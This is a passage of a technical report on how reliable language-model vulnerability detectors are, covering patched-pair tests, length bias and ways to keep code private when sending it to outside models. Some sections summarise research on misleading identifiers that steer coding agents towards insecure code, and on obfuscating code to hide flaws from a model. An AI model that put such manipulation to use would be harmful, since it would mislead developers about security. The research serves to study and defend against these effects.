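| The word "untrusted" | Flags | Clears | Flags | Clears |
| A call to `strcpy` | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| An unchecked copy | Flags | Flags | Clears | Clears |

A detector that recognised the project, its coding style or a set of library calls would, like the `strcpy` detector, pass the renaming test but fail the test with the fix. The flawed and fixed versions share all of these features, so it would give both the same answer and be right half the time. Passing the renaming test shows only that a detector doesn't depend on the replaced names, but to tell a flaw from its fix, it must use something that differs between the two versions.

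Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs for this purpose, a dataset of 13,100 vulnerable Devign functions and their patched versions. They trained each of their six detectors on ordinary Devign data and tested it on ordinary functions and on the pairs. They also trained a second copy of each detector on pairs.

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary functions | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on pairs after training on pairs |
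|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% |

A detector that misses the fix and gives both versions of a pair the same answer has an accuracy of exactly 50%. To score lower, it has to get more pairs completely backwards than completely right, where backwards means clearing the flawed version and flagging the fixed one. An average of 43.4% means that backwards pairs outnumbered correct ones by about 13 in every 100. For CodeBERT the difference was 41 in every 100.

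Wrong labels can't explain this. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable, 23 were not and 9 were unclear. Even if the 9 unclear functions were also safe, a perfect detector would score 84%, because in 32 of the 100 pairs it would give both versions the same answer and have one marked wrong.

The exact figures are less certain. VulBERTa's reported accuracy on pairs is 52.7%, but its recall and false positive rate in the same results imply 72%, perhaps because each measure comes from a different stage of training. The vulnerable functions also came from an existing dataset, while the researchers extracted the patched ones from the projects, so formatting differences may have influenced the detectors.

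Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found the same reversal on PrimeVul. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 all scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in fewer than half of the 564 test pairs. They traced most of the reversal to length. In PrimeVul's training data, only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth, so a detector can learn that longer functions are riskier. But fixes usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 475 of the test pairs.

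To test this explanation, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer and inserted comments from unrelated safe functions into the vulnerable version until it was the longer one. They had first removed comments that mentioned checks, errors or safety. The table gives the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher.

| Detector | Before adding comments | After adding comments |
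|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 91% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 70% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 89% |

The flaw was the same and only the comments had changed, yet CodeBERT now appeared to recognise 91% of the flaws. When the researchers added identical comments to both versions, the detectors still ranked most pairs the wrong way round, so the difference in length mattered. A good score on pairs can therefore also come from something other than recognising the flaw. A tester should compare versions of equal length, for instance by adding harmless comments to the shorter one.

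Bian and colleagues also trained a detector to depend less on length. It ranked 59.4% of the PrimeVul pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The renaming test and the patched-pair test work best together. The tester gives the detector the flawed and fixed versions of each function, each with its original names and again with placeholder names, and counts the functions for which all four answers are right. Random guessing would get all four right for one function in 16. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) uses a similar rule for prompted models, though without renaming. Under its stricter scoring policy, a pair counts only if the model gives a valid and correct answer for every function in it.

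### Which findings hold for newer models

The effect of misleading names has the best support on recent models. Wu and colleagues found it with function names in vulnerability detection, in models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Other studies found related effects in different tasks. Shen and colleagues found that confusing names led models to choose the wrong description of a program. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that names chosen to suggest a weakness steered six coding agents towards insecure code more often than random or neutral names did. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examined reasoning models and traced some of their misreadings to misleading names, not to the structure of the code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed readable code from deliberately obscured code.

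There is less evidence on patched pairs. Bian and colleagues published in November 2026, but the four detectors they found to rank pairs backwards are small models from several years earlier. *VulInstruct* (2025) describes PrimeVul's pairs as particularly challenging even for state-of-the-art language models, and *PatchCon* (2026) says that telling vulnerable code from its patched version remains difficult. These general assessments don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

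The results on formatting, word counts and length may not apply to prompted models, since a model that hasn't trained on a dataset's labels has less opportunity to learn that dataset's quirks.

Models that can write working exploits, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can be given a more direct version of the patched-pair test. The tester gives the model the flawed program with placeholder names, asks for an exploit, and runs the exploit against both the flawed and the fixed program. If the exploit works only on the flawed program, the model has found something that the fix removed. This result doesn't depend on a dataset's labels or on the model's explanation.

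## Renaming code to protect privacy

A company that uses an outside model to look for flaws has to send it source code, which can reveal confidential information. For example, a function called `open_northbank_feed` reveals a customer's name. Other names can reveal an unreleased product or the layout of an internal network, and strings may contain server addresses, database queries or passwords. The company can replace these names and strings with placeholders before sending the code.

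### Who should not see the names

In *NOIR*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that over 80% of companies using cloud-hosted generative AI have major concerns about data security and leaks of intellectual property, and that nearly 45% report unintended data exposure. They design their protection against an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the service as agreed but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

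Renaming hides the original names from the model provider's staff and from anyone who later obtains the provider's logs. It does not protect the code from a dishonest employee inside the company, who can read the original. The provider also knows whose account sent the request, and a file path or a sentence in the prompt may name the customer that the placeholders were meant to hide.

### From the original function to a translated report

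This invented function opens a data feed for a customer called Northbank:

```c
int open_northbank_feed(const char *branch_code)
{
    char feed_path[32];

    sprintf(feed_path, "/northbank/%s/trades", branch_code);
    return connect_feed(feed_path, "svc_trades", "Winter-Heron-42");
}
```

The code has two flaws. The fixed parts of the path take up 18 bytes and the null character takes one, so a branch code longer than 13 characters overflows `feed_path`. The last argument is a hard-coded password.

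A script on the company's own computer replaces the names and strings. It uses filler of equal length in the format string, so the overflow survives:

```c
int FUNC0(const char *PARAM0)
{
    char VAR0[32];

    sprintf(VAR0, "/xxxxxxxxx/%s/xxxxxx", PARAM0);
    return FUNC1(VAR0, "STRING0", "STRING1");
}
```

The company sends this version and keeps the map:

| Placeholder | Original |
|---|---|
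| FUNC0 | `open_northbank_feed` |
| FUNC1 | `connect_feed` |
| PARAM0 | `branch_code` |
| VAR0 | `feed_path` |
| Filler on line 5 | `"/northbank/%s/trades"` |
| `"STRING0"` | `"svc_trades"` |
| `"STRING1"` | Not stored, see line 6 of the original |

Suppose the model flags FUNC0 for writing past the end of VAR0 when PARAM0 is longer than 13 characters. The script replaces each placeholder with the original name, so the developer reads that `open_northbank_feed` writes past the end of `feed_path` when `branch_code` is longer than 13 characters. Line numbers still match if the script has kept the original line breaks.

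A suggested repair is harder to translate than a report, because the model may add a new variable. If it calls that variable VAR1 and the map already uses VAR1 for something in another file, the script will insert the wrong name. The script should therefore check the repair for placeholders that weren't in the code it sent.

He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ECCC*, built a research prototype that works this way for writing Python code. It replaces identifiers with placeholders such as VAR1 and FUNC2, removes the text of comments, and keeps the map from placeholders to original names only in working memory. A small local model then checks for leftover names, and the prototype repeats the replacement if any remain. The prototype then sends the code to a larger model in the cloud, restores the names in the reply, and tests the result locally.

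Keeping the map only in memory leaves no file to leak, but a security team may need it weeks later to translate a report. A saved map needs the same protection as the source code, since it contains everything the company wanted to hide.

Three language models gave the prototype 10 out of 10 for privacy, compared with 2 for unaltered code. A score of 10 means only that no original identifier remained, so it doesn't measure what someone could work out from the rest of the code. The researchers also didn't test whether the cloud model could find vulnerabilities.

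Few finished tools do anything similar. *LLM Anonymizer*, a small command-line program, uses a local language model to anonymize code before it goes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. LBNL, a US national laboratory, recommends replacing personal data with placeholders before sending text to a cloud model, and advises users to test the process on their own data. No established vulnerability scanner appears to document renaming code for privacy, and Li and colleagues say only that developers "may" mask names, so the practice is still mostly a proposal.

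### A password that is also the flaw

Replacing the password with `"STRING1"` protects it but also hides the flaw from the model.

A more informative placeholder such as `"PASSWORD0"` would let the model report a hard-coded password without seeing it. But the script can choose that label only if something has already recognised the string as a password, in which case the company doesn't need the outside model to find the flaw.

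A company is therefore better off searching for passwords and keys locally, recording what it finds, and then replacing every string, flagged or not. Any password the search missed will then stay inside the company, although the outside model probably won't find it either. The company should also change any password it finds.

Anonmyz, an early-stage open-source program, handles part of this job. It sits between the user and the model provider, replaces secrets in each request with placeholders, and restores the secrets in the reply. Its demonstration passes four fake secrets through the program and checks that a mock provider never receives them. It also tests a reply that arrives in pieces, with one placeholder split between two of them.

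### What placeholders leave visible

Even without its names, the Northbank function clearly builds a path from its argument and passes it to another function with two fixed strings. An experienced programmer might guess that those strings are a username and password. Most of what remains visible is also what a model needs to find flaws:

| Still visible | What it can reveal | Effect of hiding it |
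|---|---|---|
| Operations and their order | The algorithm, such as a secret pricing formula | Usually hides the flaw too |
| Library calls | Which database, encryption or payment software the company uses | Hides operations such as `strcpy` |
| Numbers | Interest rates, limits and network ports | Can make it impossible to check buffer sizes |
| Structure | How the company divides its software into parts | Makes data harder to follow |
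| Comments | Anything a programmer wrote, including customers' names | Leaves the program unchanged, so remove them |

Renaming does little to protect a company whose secret is the algorithm itself. It is more useful when the code is ordinary but the names identify a customer or project.

### How well models guess the missing names

A provider could also ask a model to guess the original names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such guesses succeed. The researchers collected and compiled 51 recent Java projects, then used three commercial or open-source tools to replace the names of classes, methods (functions that belong to a class) and fields with short meaningless ones such as `a`. They converted the compiled programs back to source code and asked three models to restore the names.

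The test covered about 176,000 methods, counting each tool's version of a method separately. The researchers told the models which names to restore. This suits a comparison with placeholders, because a name like VAR0 is obviously a replacement. The table shows the percentage of names that each model restored exactly, averaged over methods.

| What the model saw besides the method | Qwen3-30B | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
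|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
| An outline of the class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
| The whole class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| The whole class and any direct callers and callees | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |
| Related code found by a search of the project | 5.79 | 5.48 | 14.31 |
| One or two lookups chosen by the model | 5.90 | 5.31 | 12.09 |

Field names were the easiest to restore. When given the search results, DeepSeek got 32.93% of them exactly right, compared with 10.43% of method names and 13.26% of class names. Four older techniques averaged 1.86% across all names.

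Counting only exact matches understates how much a provider could learn. In one example, a model restored three of five names exactly and guessed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. Both wrong guesses still describe what the code does. But a model couldn't infer the word "Northbank" from the Northbank function's operations, so it would have to get it from somewhere else. Placeholders probably protect arbitrary names, such as those of customers and projects, much better than descriptive ones, but the study doesn't report results for the two kinds separately.

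Several details limit how far the figures apply to placeholder code. The study didn't ask the models to restore local variables, and one of the three tools left those names readable. Strings also stayed readable in the main test. In a smaller test on 100 methods, encrypting the strings as well changed two models' scores for similarity in meaning by less than half a point, so hiding strings may do little to stop a model from guessing names. All the models had openly available weights, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, so a provider with a stronger model could probably do better.

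The table also shows a conflict between privacy and detection. Adding the surrounding class and neighbouring functions raised DeepSeek's exact matches from 9.86% to 16.42%. A vulnerability detector often needs the same context, for example to determine whether a caller has already checked a length. Sending one function at a time reveals less, but it also gives the model less evidence of flaws.

A company might use false names instead of neutral ones, and the April 2026 case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* gives some reason to think they would persist. Its author put wrong names into two JavaScript programs, obscured the code with an automatic tool, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make it readable again. In the main program, a simulation of forces, "attraction" replaced "repulsion", and the wrong name survived in all 12 runs across four prompts, three of which told the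 model to check the names. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, the wrong name appeared in only one of five runs.

But false names wouldn't hide what the code does. In 15 of 17 runs, the model kept a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or in its explanation. It also corrected wrong names when the rest of the code was readable, as it is in code with placeholders. The study covers two programs and mainly one model, and one person designed and scored the tests. Misleading function names can also push a model towards the wrong verdict when a company uses it to look for flaws.

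### Matching renamed code to a public source

If part of the code comes from an open-source project, a provider may be able to identify it by applying the same placeholder scheme to public code and looking for identical text. It can speed up the search by reducing each function to a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the code without its names. Similar methods compare short runs of instructions, so they can match code even after small edits.

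One match can also reveal information about the company's private code. Suppose the provider recognises FUNC7 as `png_read_row` from the image library libpng. If the company used one map for the whole project, the provider can now identify every call to that function in the private code. The match may also reveal which version of the library the company uses, and therefore which published flaws its code might have.

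New projects contain some public code too. Queyrut and colleagues compared their projects with OLMo's published training data and removed between 188 and 249 matching methods from each tool's test set, or fewer than one in 200. To exclude common boilerplate, they counted a match only if it had at least 50 tokens and appeared in fewer than 100 documents in the main code collection. Companies that copy more open-source code would have more matches.

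Matching also depends on having the right source code to compare against. Queyrut and colleagues tested Anti-ProGuard, a fingerprint-matching tool, with a database built from 1,684 Android apps. It restored no names exactly in their new projects. A provider with a large collection of public code would have a better chance of finding a match, and a model may recognise well-known code from its training without any database.

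A company can reduce this risk by leaving unmodified open-source libraries out of the request and checking their versions against public lists of vulnerabilities. Where private code calls these libraries, the original library names can stay because they help the model find flaws. Using a new map of replacement names for each request makes it harder to link requests to each other.

### Measuring the cost in missed flaws

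Li and colleagues' detectors missed more vulnerabilities after renaming, but a company can't use an average from public C code to predict how many flaws it will miss in its own. Before adopting renaming, a team should run the paired test on the old versions of functions it has already fixed and count the flaws that the model finds only with the original names.

This comparison exposes the original code to the provider, so the team could use code that is no longer sensitive or that it has already published. It could also run both versions through a model on its own computers, although that model may depend on names to a different degree.

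Suppose the model finds 45 of 60 old flaws with the original names and 41 with placeholders. If it found two new flaws after renaming, the team would have missed six of the original 45, or 13%, and the two new ones would partly offset that loss. Running the model twice on the original code shows how many of these changes happen by chance.

A small test can't rule out a loss. If the model finds 60 flaws in the original code and all 60 again after renaming, the true loss could still be 5%, because a test of this size would miss such a loss about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team should also read any flaws the model misses after renaming, since most may be of one type, such as permission checks.

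Renaming only the sensitive names preserves more of the code's meaning. `northbank_limit` can become `customer_limit`, which hides the customer but still describes the variable, and `is_admin` can often stay as it is. The team has to decide which names are sensitive, and names that look harmless may still identify a project in combination. A colleague who doesn't know the project can check for this by trying to identify it from the altered code.

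### When the weakness is the secret

Some companies might also want to hide the flaws in their code from the provider. Gülay and Yılmaz (2025), in *Mitigating information leakage in large language models*, treat a model's ability to find vulnerabilities as a possible leak, because attackers could exploit what it reveals. They took 400 vulnerable C and Python snippets, covering 51 types of weakness, altered them in several ways, and tested whether ChatGPT-4o mini detected fewer flaws.

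Renaming identifiers and altering comments had little effect on detection. Adding code that never runs and rearranging the control flow reduced detection the most. Encoding the whole program also reduced it greatly, but damaged the code's function too much to be practical.

A company that wants a vulnerability report, by contrast, needs the model to find flaws, so any change that hides a flaw from the model makes the report less useful. If the model does find the flaw, the provider can read about it in the report. Hiding weaknesses makes sense only when the company wants something else from the model, such as documentation or help with an unrelated bug. For a company that wants flaws found, the small effect of renaming is encouraging, although the result comes from one older model and snippets that all contained a flaw.

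A company that renames its code before sending it to a provider for analysis can at most hide which product contains a flaw. The provider still learns that some function called FUNC0 has an overflow, and other clues may identify the product.

### Other ways to keep code private

In *CodeCipher*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2024) build a table that swaps one token for another, and use a model to adjust the table so that the model's answers stay as good as possible. The table can replace keywords as well as names. In one illustration, the Python keyword `def` becomes `ret`.

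On 164 short programming problems, CodeLlama-7B solved 50.60% with the original code, 47.56% with the learned replacements and 42.68% with renamed identifiers. The learned replacements were only slightly harder to reverse. A model asked to restore 200 altered samples recovered 34% of the original tokens, compared with 38% after ordinary renaming.

Lin and colleagues tested code completion, summarisation and translation, but not vulnerability detection. Their method is risky for that purpose because swapping an operator or keyword could remove or create a flaw. None of their altered samples would compile, so a tester couldn't use a compiler to check that the flaw had survived.

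NOIR splits the model instead of altering the code's text. The company runs the first and last few layers on its own computers, the provider runs the large middle part, and only lists of numbers pass between them. Splitting alone gives little protection. Nguyen and colleagues found that on a set of short Python problems, a provider could reconstruct code containing the original package, variable or function names in 98% of cases. NOIR therefore adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token and secretly shuffles the model's vocabulary, which cut the rate to 3.8%.

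The loss of quality can be small. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of programming tasks, success fell by 1.77% from the original model's level. Stronger privacy reduces quality more. With CodeLlama-7B on the short problems, success was 41.7% at a moderate noise setting and 32.2% at the strongest tested. The company's computing costs are about a tenth of those for running the whole model. But the provider has to support the split and share part of the model, which rules out most closed models. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only on writing code.

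A model that runs entirely inside the company needs no placeholders and can read every name and string, but such models used to be much weaker than cloud models. In He and colleagues' comparison, a local model compressed to fit on one consumer graphics card solved 40.1% of a standard set of Python problems, while the cloud model solved 86.6%. The same local model solved 65.2% without compression, so compression caused much of the gap.

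That gap has narrowed for companies that can afford a server. Queyrut and colleagues cite results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 82.7, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Small specialised detectors are another option. PDBERT, which has only 125 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% on Li and colleagues' newer code after fine-tuning, compared with 62.7% for GPT-4o mini with its best prompt. Today's leading models may well do better than GPT-4o mini.

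| Approach | What the provider receives | Main obstacle to finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Readable code without its names and strings | Some evidence is lost |
| CodeCipher | Garbled code | The replacements may change the flaw |
| NOIR | Numbers from inside the model | The provider must share part of the model |
| Local model | Nothing | The company needs the hardware, and the model may be weaker |
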